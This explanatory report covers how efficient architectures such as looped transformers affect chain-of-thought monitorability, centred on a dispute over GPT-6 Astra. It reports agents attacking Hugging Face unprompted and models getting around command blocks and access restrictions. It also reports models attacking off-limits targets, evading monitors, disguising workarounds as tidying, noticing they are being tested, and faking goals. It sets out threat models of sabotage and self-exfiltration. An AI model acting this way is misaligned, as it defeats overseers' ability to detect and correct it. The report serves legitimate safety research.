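# Efficient AI architectures and the interpretability of frontier models

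## How a language model computes and what people can read of it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and commands by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. The most capable are called frontier models. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which use other software to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Whoever oversees an agent needs a way to tell what it is doing and why. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output. It covers the numbers inside the network, which have always been hard to read, and the notes that many recent models write before they answer, which are mostly in ordinary language.

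Developers compete on what their models can do and on what each answer costs. Several changes that help with both also affect how much of its reasoning a model does inside the network and how much it writes down. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning people will still be able to follow after these changes, and their disagreement depends on a few facts about how models compute.

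### From tokens to text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and converts each token into a string of numbers, as Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, combines them with information from other positions in the text, and passes new numbers up. Researchers call the numbers produced along the way activations. The model's parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, determine how each layer transforms its input. Quanta Magazine describes a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 124 million parameters.

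A forward pass is one run through the network's layers, from first to last, and it produces one token. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating until the network produces a token that marks the end. The transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, works this way.

A reasoning model uses the same loop to work through a problem before answering. Given a maths problem, it first writes out its working, often at length, and then the answer. The working is called its chain of thought (CoT). The model produces both the working and the answer as tokens, and each new pass takes in everything that earlier passes wrote. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain to a scratchpad on which the model leaves notes to itself, because it can do only a limited amount in a single step of computation.

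### Why long reasoning goes through text

That limit comes from the number of layers, which the developer chooses before training. Suppose a calculation has twenty steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, and a network has enough layers to do five of them in one pass. After the first pass, the network has the result of step five. Any answer it gives at that point is a guess, because fifteen steps remain.

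A second pass alone does not help. The network can look back at activations from earlier positions in the text, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. The result of step five comes from the top layer, so no layer in the next pass can use it. If the model writes that result down as a token, the token enters at the bottom layer, and the second pass can continue from step five to step ten. Two more passes reach step twenty, leaving three intermediate results in the text for anyone to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, makes the general point that information in a transformer can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought.

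This holds only if the steps depend on one another. A network can add twenty numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in five rounds, which fit into the single pass of the example.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps small transformers can track without writing them down. The task uses sixty rearrangements of five objects. The model is given a row of these rearrangements and has to name the one that results from applying them in order. Models that wrote down the running result after every step got every row right, up to the longest tested, 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to about one in sixty, which is chance. Models that answered without any intermediate steps could track about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Adding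 layers therefore lets a model do more unwritten reasoning, but any fixed number of layers will fail on a long enough row.

The same experiments suggest that the count of four passes in the example above is too optimistic. He and colleagues also trained models to write down only some of the running results, which left several steps to each pass, and those models did no better than chance. The researchers saw the same dependence on the chain in Qwen3-32B, a much larger model whose parameters anyone can download. When the task was put into words, the model got 62% of rows of four and 29% of rows of eight right with its chain, but never more than 3% without it.

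*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* supports these results with a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a logic circuit can solve, given as many written steps as the circuit has gates. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it adds a good deal on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input.

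People may still be unable to make sense of what passes through the text, since a model could in principle use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly do not, because they first learned from an enormous amount of human writing and carry its patterns into their reasoning. They also distinguish between the necessity to think out loud and the propensity to do so. A model needs to write out its reasoning on a hard task but may also do so on an easy one, and an overseer who relies on that tendency has much weaker grounds for confidence. Which tasks are easy enough to do without written reasoning depends on the model's design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring this by opaque serial depth, the longest run of dependent computing steps between one readable point and the next.

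### Reading activations and reading text

Anyone who has the model's parameters can see all of its activations, but these are very long lists of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need special tools to interpret them. A common one is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect from the activations whether some property is present. Researchers can also alter the activations along a direction that a probe has found and see whether the output changes.

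In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-14B, a mid-sized open model, examine 200 pieces of code for security flaws, then recorded its activations as it reread its own analyses. Probes of these activations detected quite well whether an analysis contained a given step, such as identifying a flaw. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the result did not show that the probes detected anything beyond the text. The researchers then removed the component of the activations associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random component. This is some evidence that the component affects the verdict, but it took considerable effort to obtain and covers only one kind of statement in one model. Korbak and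 colleagues judged in 2025 that turning such methods into reliable tools for overseeing agents would require further research breakthroughs.

A person can read a chain of thought without such tools. So can another model, which makes it practical to check far more text than human staff could. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

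Users often don't see the original chain of thought, because some providers show a summary instead. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can omit hesitations and corrections that would be useful to a monitor. Here, "chain of thought" means the original unless otherwise noted.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is legible if a person, or a simpler model acting for one, can understand it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4. A chain can get full marks even if its reasoning is confused or irrelevant to the answer, so they also score coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. Five models from 2025 scored above 97% of the maximum for legibility and above 95% for coverage. Another model did the grading,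 and the chains came from hard problems that the five models had solved.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can check this directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret the computation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Exame also describes a criticism of this test by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

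Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still help with this, because a model that is cheating on a task often writes that it is going to. A monitor may also have all the information it needs and still reach the wrong conclusion.

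In one code analysis from the study by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-14B examined a program that measures a piece of text, sets aside enough memory for two copies, and makes the copies. The model argued that a character hidden inside the text, one that marks where text ends, would make the program measure too little, so the copies would overflow the memory. The argument is easy to follow but wrong, because the copying stops at the same character as the measuring. A jury of three OpenAI models, which had the code, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

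The chain was perfectly legible, and it may well have been faithful too, since a model can actually reach its answer through a bad argument. The jury monitoring it still missed the error, and across three models the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert with the same material caught the error, so the failure was due to this jury as much as to the text. A claim that a model is monitorable therefore means little unless we know who or what is monitoring it.

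### Four ways to gain on capability and cost

A developer pays once to train a model and again each time it answers. Each token of an answer requires a forward pass, and the computation in a pass grows with the number of parameters it uses, so the price of a task depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes and how much computation each one takes. The hardware also needs enough memory to hold the parameters. Four methods of reducing different parts of these costs matter for legibility.

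The oldest is scale, which means training with more parameters, text and computing power. Larger models are more capable, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning. When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of four open models on a set of competition maths problems, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest did best. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which are better at predicting text before any reasoning training also reason better without a chain. Larger models need more memory and cost more to train and more per token, but they may need fewer tokens, so the price per task can move either way. Инк, a Russian business outlet, describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain sometimes matched a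 stronger one with a short chain. The small model was easier to check but used more computing power overall.

A mixture-of-experts model has many parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The developer divides certain layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. One recent model tested in Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* uses about 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports experiments that varied the pool from 2 to 256 experts while keeping the number used for each token the same. For a given amount of training compute, the models with larger pools learned better, and their advantage grew with the compute, though the experiments were small next to a frontier training run. The design saves compute in training and on each token,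 but it doesn't save memory, because the next token may use any of the experts and the hardware has to keep them all ready. An expert layer is still one layer, so the design doesn't by itself let a model take more steps before it has to write something down. If it affects legibility, the effect is more likely to show in the activations.

Architectures that reason without text change how many steps a model can complete before it writes a token. In latent reasoning, the model carries intermediate results forward as activations, which researchers often call neuralese, instead of writing them down. Quanta Magazine describes an experimental model, Coconut, that feeds the numbers from its last layer back into its first. On one logic test, Coconut matched a comparable model that wrote its steps out, using about a tenth of the tokens. On elementary maths, it used about a third of the tokens but got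 34% right, compared with 43% for the other model. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so a few layers can do the work of many. This saves memory and may save written tokens, but every extra loop takes computing time. The network in the example above could run through its layers four times and complete all twenty steps in a single forward pass, and the three intermediate results would never appear as text.

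Outcome-based training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends only on the result, such as whether the number is correct or the code passes its tests, so the developer doesn't have to pay people to write or mark worked solutions. This method has produced models that are much better at long problems. It uses a lot of training compute because the model has to write out all those attempts, and the resulting models write long chains of reasoning that add to the price of every task. A developer can shorten the chains by rewarding brevity, but then the reward no longer depends only on the result. Korbak and colleagues see a risk either way. Rewarding features of the chain may teach the model to write reasoning that no longer shows how it reached its answer, but if the reward ignores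 the chain, the model has no particular reason to keep writing in readable English.

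## The dispute over the architecture of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, says that OpenAI looped only a portion of the model and that the method saves computing power on each prompt. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, The Information reported that the technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which relays TechCrunch's coverage in Turkish, adds that OpenAI was making only limited use of the technique and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind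 had also been discussing it.

An attack in July made the news worse. A large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what had happened. He called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Before OpenAI had replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a nonprofit that works on AI safety standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

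Others worried about the models that would come after Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, was most worried that OpenAI would scale the approach up until all or nearly all of the model's reasoning was hidden, according to Mynet. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, warned that OpenAI could end chain-of-thought monitoring by greatly increasing the number of loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Testing whether people can still follow Astra's reasoning can't settle these worries, because they are about how many loops OpenAI and its competitors will use in later models.

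Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X. He called the reporting "confused" and said he wanted to keep it from setting off a race toward models that nobody can monitor. The one technical fact he gave, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, is that the depth of the computation (essentially opaque serial depth) in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn also quotes him as saying that monitoring could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

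If the figure is right, it rules out the most alarming interpretations of the news. A network that could do five dependent steps in a pass could now do ten at most, so it would still have to use text for a calculation of twenty steps. The figure is less useful for more precise estimates, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023, and outsiders therefore have a ratio without the number it refers to. It also compares Astra with a model from three years earlier, whereas assessing a recent drop in monitorability requires a comparison with Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a factor of two may matter, since doubling the layers from four to eight more than tripled the number of unwritten steps in the small transformers that He and colleagues trained.

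### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, together with the results of its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledged a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

In the main tests, Astra does a task and a second model, usually GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor. The monitor answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra's code cheats on the tests it was supposed to pass. It sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI compares the monitor's verdicts with the known facts and computes a score called g-mean², which is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

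Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths, as did monitors given everything. Monitors given only actions did better on Astra, partly because its final answers more often mentioned the hint or opinion that had influenced them. For some tests, though, OpenAI attributed the better action-only scores to quirks of the monitor or the grading.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains were shorter than Sol's, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence that a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed for longer chains. This is somewhat reassuring about Astra's longer chains, but the comparison overstates how well Astra can be monitored in actual use. Users pick a level of reasoning effort, not a number of tokens.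 At medium effort, Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's, and it scored lower in almost every test.

Two tests, one using health questions that mention a patient's opinion and the other looking at destructive actions, showed a problem that length does not explain. The detail the testers added shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the chain looked independent of that detail, even when the chain was long. OpenAI describes this as a remaining loss of faithfulness and legibility. In a third test, which sets coding tasks that the model can't complete honestly, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting around a restriction. OpenAI did not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. A developer can address missing text by having the model write more, which takes more compute, but more text of this kind wouldn't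 help a monitor much.

CoT controllability rose far more sharply. The test suite, CoT-Control, pairs benchmark problems with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. OpenAI reported results for three sets of exam-style questions, grouped by chain length because models follow such instructions less reliably in longer chains. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5 Thinking, 1.7%. These rates apply only to chains of that length.

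In one example, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters in the chain. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain on whether to follow the instruction, then reasoned normally. Sol switched mostly to symbols and never followed the instruction. Astra followed it from the first word, and all three got the answer right. In another example, OpenAI told the models not to think about a trivia question in the chain. Astra used its chain to describe sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. It evidently didn't need the chain to find the answer, which shows how controllability and no-CoT capability can go together, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning can fill its chain with anything.

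AISI ran its own tests, which OpenAI published alongside these. With AISI's instructions, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, though compliance again fell as chains of thought got longer. AISI also found that Astra could solve much harder maths problems without a chain of thought than earlier models could. Its staff could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, though they expected some to make sense in context. They had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in long tasks. AISI ran out of time to test monitorability when Astra acts as an agent, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

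In adversarial tests, OpenAI tried to get the models to escape detection, and Astra did so more often than Sol. OpenAI concluded that the risk is probably limited mostly to tasks that need no written reasoning.

### Less monitorable but better behaved

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it did better than Sol on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits set for it. In one test, a second model blocks a command that the agent tries to run. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In another, the agent meets a warning or an access restriction in a simulated workplace. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult hacking exercises with an off-limits target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of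 runs, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that the models have in normal use.

The largest test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff in a simulated environment. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra was flagged more often than Sol, however, for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI made these judgements by reading the models' chains of thought, and its other tests had found that Astra's chains contain less incriminating information than Sol's, so some of the improvement may come from Astra writing less down. The hacking exercises are better evidence on this point because an attack on the off-limits target counts whether or not the model writes about it.

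Another problem is that Astra's chains of thought more often showed awareness of being in an evaluation, in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks against 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation that had three days with a near-final version, saw such remarks in about half of its samples at maximum effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. AISI found that Astra attacked outside software projects in simulated security exercises in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. On 9 September OpenAI revised this part of the card to stress that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

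Astra may well be better behaved than Sol. But OpenAI is relying on good behaviour to make up for weaker monitoring, and monitoring is one of its main ways of checking behaviour. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it did not say what the limit is.

### Pachocki's explanation

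Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why he expected the decline to continue. He calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for finding out whether its alignment methods work. This approach relies on outcome-based training, which gives a model no direct reason to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chains of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make them presentable, and it has since tried not to supervise the reasoning itself.

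The first difficulty is that reasoning is no longer separate from the rest of what a model writes. Agents use tools and exchange messages with people and other agents while working through a problem. Pachocki points out that developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the line between the text they grade and the text they mean to leave alone. The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, which fits the controllability figures. The third is that better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

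Pachocki doesn't discuss Astra's architecture or say how much each of the three factors contributes, and he gives no measurements. He hopes that researchers can strengthen the chain of thought or combine it with monitors that read activations, but he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much developers trust their monitoring. Pachocki has an obvious interest in the matter, but his explanation is still uncomfortable for OpenAI. The company could remove the looping if that were the cause, whereas a decline that comes with better pretraining would affect every stronger model it builds.

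### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability before they joined the company, and all three say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. Hindustan Times reports that the dismissals followed an investigation into the leak to The Information, in which, according to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason he was given was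 how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and Wang wrote that it had cited her access to an executive's email, access she said she had asked the company to remove. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what they had described in an open letter, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The two sides are closer on monitorability itself, since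 OpenAI said it agreed with the letter that preserving it requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

### What is known about the design and the cause

OpenAI has confirmed little about how Astra works. Pachocki's statement about depth is on the record. Kahn also reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that the model uses some looping. But this is Kahn's paraphrase, and OpenAI's discussion of monitorability refers only to "any architectural changes". Neither that discussion nor Pachocki's essay gives the number of loops, the layers involved or the depth used in training. The specific claim that Astra uses recurrent depth still comes from The Information's report.

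Outside experts have had to work around this gap. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. An Understanding AI article published some weeks after the dismissals treats the looping as established but relies on Pachocki's September post for the extent of the looping. Independent checks may not settle the matter soon, because companies guard their designs closely. Hindustan Times reports, for example, that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but excluded model architectures.

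Astra still reasons in text, whichever account of its design is correct, despite a circulating claim that it has stopped. It writes chains of thought that AISI's staff could mostly follow, and OpenAI has published samples of them.

Whether looping made those chains shorter or less informative is a separate question. Understanding AI says the decline in monitorability seems to be partly a by-product of the new design. This is reasonable, since looping reduces the need to write, and OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to short chains and a reduced need to put reasoning into words. But a larger model, or one with better pretraining, would also need to write less, so the same short chains would appear whether the cause was looping or one of these other changes.

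OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for the change in CoT controllability, but it made no equivalent statement in the card about monitorability as a whole. It was also "fairly confident" that it had not put significant direct pressure on the CoT by grading it, which does not rule out the indirect pressure that Pachocki describes.

OpenAI's figures on controllability give some support to its view. Compliance rose about ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to Understanding AI, OpenAI introduced looping in a later model. Compliance also increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. An architecture that stays the same throughout training can't explain that increase by itself, although it might make a model more responsive to the training. OpenAI also found that controllability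 rises with no-CoT capability. This suggests that looping is not the cause if the capability comes from scale and pretraining, but looping may have contributed if it supplied part of the capability.

The Astra case therefore does not by itself show that looping caused the decline, though looping may have contributed. Astra differs from Sol in pretraining data, reinforcement learning and general ability, as well as in whatever OpenAI changed in the architecture. To isolate the effect of looping, researchers would need to compare two models with the same data and training, one looped and one not, measuring how much each writes and how well a monitor can use it. OpenAI reported no such comparison when it discussed Astra's monitorability, though it returned to the causes in a November 2026 study.

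## Four positions on whether efficiency will make models opaque

Although Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Pachocki reacted very differently to the news about Astra, all three co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. They agree that written reasoning is valuable for safety and may not last, but disagree about what is most likely to end it. Some other researchers give ordinary technical and commercial reasons why it may survive, and others doubt that safety should depend on it. Some people hold parts of several of these positions.

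### Opaque architectures are the decisive danger

Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI's new architecture, if the report about it was true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim. The argument behind this kind of alarm, which Kokotajlo shares, has six premises:

1. People who oversee AI agents rely heavily on what the agents write while reasoning, and no other method is ready to replace it.
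2. The most harmful things an agent could do require long planning.
3. A transformer can plan at length only by writing down intermediate results, because each forward pass has a limited number of steps.
4. People can understand most of what it writes, because it learned to write from human text.
5. An architecture that carries results forward as activations lifts the limit, so an agent could plan at length without writing.
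6. If this makes one company's models much better or cheaper, its competitors will have to do the same.

If all six are true, a single change in design could remove the best means of oversight across the whole industry.

Korbak and colleagues expect most of the gravest harms, such as an agent sabotaging its developer's work or copying its own parameters to an outside computer, to require planning, and therefore somewhere to keep intermediate results. They argue that a transformer needs to keep these results in text, which people can understand by default, and they call this the externalized reasoning property. They don't claim that all the reasoning ends up in the text, since a model could write down the harmless steps of a plan and work out the incriminating ones in its activations. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

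Korbak and colleagues list several ways written reasoning has already helped. Monitors have caught models exploiting flaws in their training, or obeying malicious instructions on a website, because the models plainly wrote that they were doing so. Chains of thought have also shown models pretending to have goals that people would approve of, and have helped evaluators notice that a test was broken or that the model had recognised it as a test. But the researchers say it is unclear how much of this came from habit rather than from models needing to write out their reasoning, which is what the argument about architecture depends on.

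In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave after joining OpenAI, Korbak (2025) described it as luck that current models reason in writing. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected to build agents that reasoned entirely in long lists of numbers, so overseers could have judged only their behaviour. He named four threats to written reasoning and called a move to architectures that reason in activations "probably most worrying". He also thinks researchers sometimes overstate how unfaithful chains of thought are, because they test models on tasks that don't need a chain, where the written reasoning can be just for show.

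*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that UK AISI published in May 2026, gives the best support for the claim that nothing else is ready to replace the chain of thought for monitoring. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. They judged that the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring. Watching only what an agent does works when harmful actions are obviously harmful, and methods for reading activations are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of the report, warns that one of the strongest sources of oversight would disappear if latent reasoning replaced text. The experts disagreed about whether this will happen, so the report is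 better evidence of how much oversight people would lose than of how likely the loss is.

Taylor and colleagues extend the worry from reasoning to memory. Agents now keep notes and send messages in text. Future agents might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their own parameters as they work. They could then carry information from one task to the next in a form nobody can read, even if they still wrote out their reasoning on each task.

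Developers might want to get rid of text because it carries so little information. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, quotes a calculation from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. That is roughly the size of a single number in the activations, and the network has thousands of these numbers at each position. If it had 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the token would carry about one five-thousandth of the 80,000 bits available. The next step may have no use for most of those bits, but the difference in capacity explains why researchers expect to gain something by sending the activations themselves back into the network. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, by one of the people behind *AI 2027*, says the scenario included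 this technique as a prelude to AIs that escape human monitoring.

The premise about competition is a prediction about how companies will behave, which is hard to test in advance. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, says disclosing less reasoning is a commercial advantage and accuses OpenAI of starting a race for it. A commenter on the Aether post predicted that if latent reasoning brought a real breakthrough, all AI companies would adopt it once they had dealt with the models' immediate behavioral problems. If so, one company holding back would achieve little, which is why Kokotajlo wants an industry standard.

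Secrecy may add to the pressure toward latent reasoning. A competitor that obtains a model's written reasoning can train its own model on it, whereas activations from a different network would be much harder to use. But this incentive is probably weak, because a company can already hide the chain of thought from its customers while letting its own staff read it. Latent reasoning would add protection mainly against leaks and theft.

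Korbak and colleagues want developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They don't call for a ban on new architectures. A developer could still choose one without a readable chain of thought, but it should explain the decision in the model's documentation. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They also allow that a developer might accept slightly worse monitoring if supervising the reasoning had made the model much better behaved. Users could report problems if they saw the chains of thought, but Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing them, because of the same pressure that led OpenAI to hide them in o1-preview.

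### General progress makes models less legible

Pachocki and Raschka both think that critics put too much emphasis on looping. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Whatever makes a model more capable also tends to let it do more inside the network, whether the gain comes from size, data or training.
2. A more capable model needs fewer written steps and makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing.
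3. Running text through the same layers twice is much like having twice as many layers.
4. Companies will keep making their models more capable, with or without loops.

Chains of thought will therefore get shorter and less informative even if nobody builds another looped model.

Raschka compares loops with layers using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026. It has 22 layers and sends its activations through all of them twice, for 44 layers' worth of computation. A conventional model with 44 different layers would do about as much computation per token and need as much memory for earlier tokens. Neither model outputs any text partway through the 44 steps, so anyone who accepts the conventional model has little reason to object to the looped one's legibility.

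To make the point about capability, Raschka compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Luna uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, much as a less prepared student needs more scratch paper in an exam. Yet he doubts that anyone is seriously worried that Sol is so much less interpretable. The only concern he considers valid is that looped models might write misleading chains of thought more often than other models, and he sees no strong evidence that they do.

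Pachocki agrees that architecture is not the main cause, but he is much more worried about the result. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Which of them is right about the danger depends on what a stronger model leaves out of its chain of thought. A monitor loses fairly little if the model leaves out dead ends and arithmetic slips, but it loses the evidence it needs if the model leaves out the consideration that decided the answer. OpenAI found that Astra's chains often lacked such evidence, which supports Pachocki's view.

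The position paper also supports this side more than its reputation as a warning about architecture suggests. Three of its four threats could affect an ordinary transformer: drift away from English, grading of the chain of thought and indirect pressure on it. Indirect pressure can arise because the same parameters produce the chain and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may also make its reasoning more pleasing. It can also come from raters who have seen the chain and been influenced by it. Even a developer who uses a monitor only to find and repair tasks that reward cheating may, over several training runs, be left with the kinds of cheating that the monitor can't detect.

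The comparison between loops and layers has limits, though, which some rough numbers help to show. The Aether post adapts a definition by Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic and another co-author of the position paper. Roger sets the threshold at 100,000 heavy operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, performed in sequence without the information passing through a form people can understand. The post lowers the threshold to 10,000 because current models perform only about 500 in a forward pass. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, performs 470, with five in each of its 94 layers. If its whole network ran in a loop, it would pass 10,000 on the 22nd run and 100,000 on the 213th.

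Existing looped models are nowhere near this. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, a ByteDance model that Raschka describes, runs 48 layers four times, which comes to 960 operations by the same count. He also describes an experimental model that lets its operator choose 8, 32 or 64 loops after training. Its loop contains only four layers, so even 64 loops bring the total to just 260 layers' worth of computation, or 1,300 operations. At these depths, adding a few loops is like adding a few layers. But a developer can add loops without adding parameters, perhaps without training a new model, and the main limit is the computing time each loop takes. Shlegeris's worry about a large increase in loops is therefore consistent with Raschka's account of small increases.

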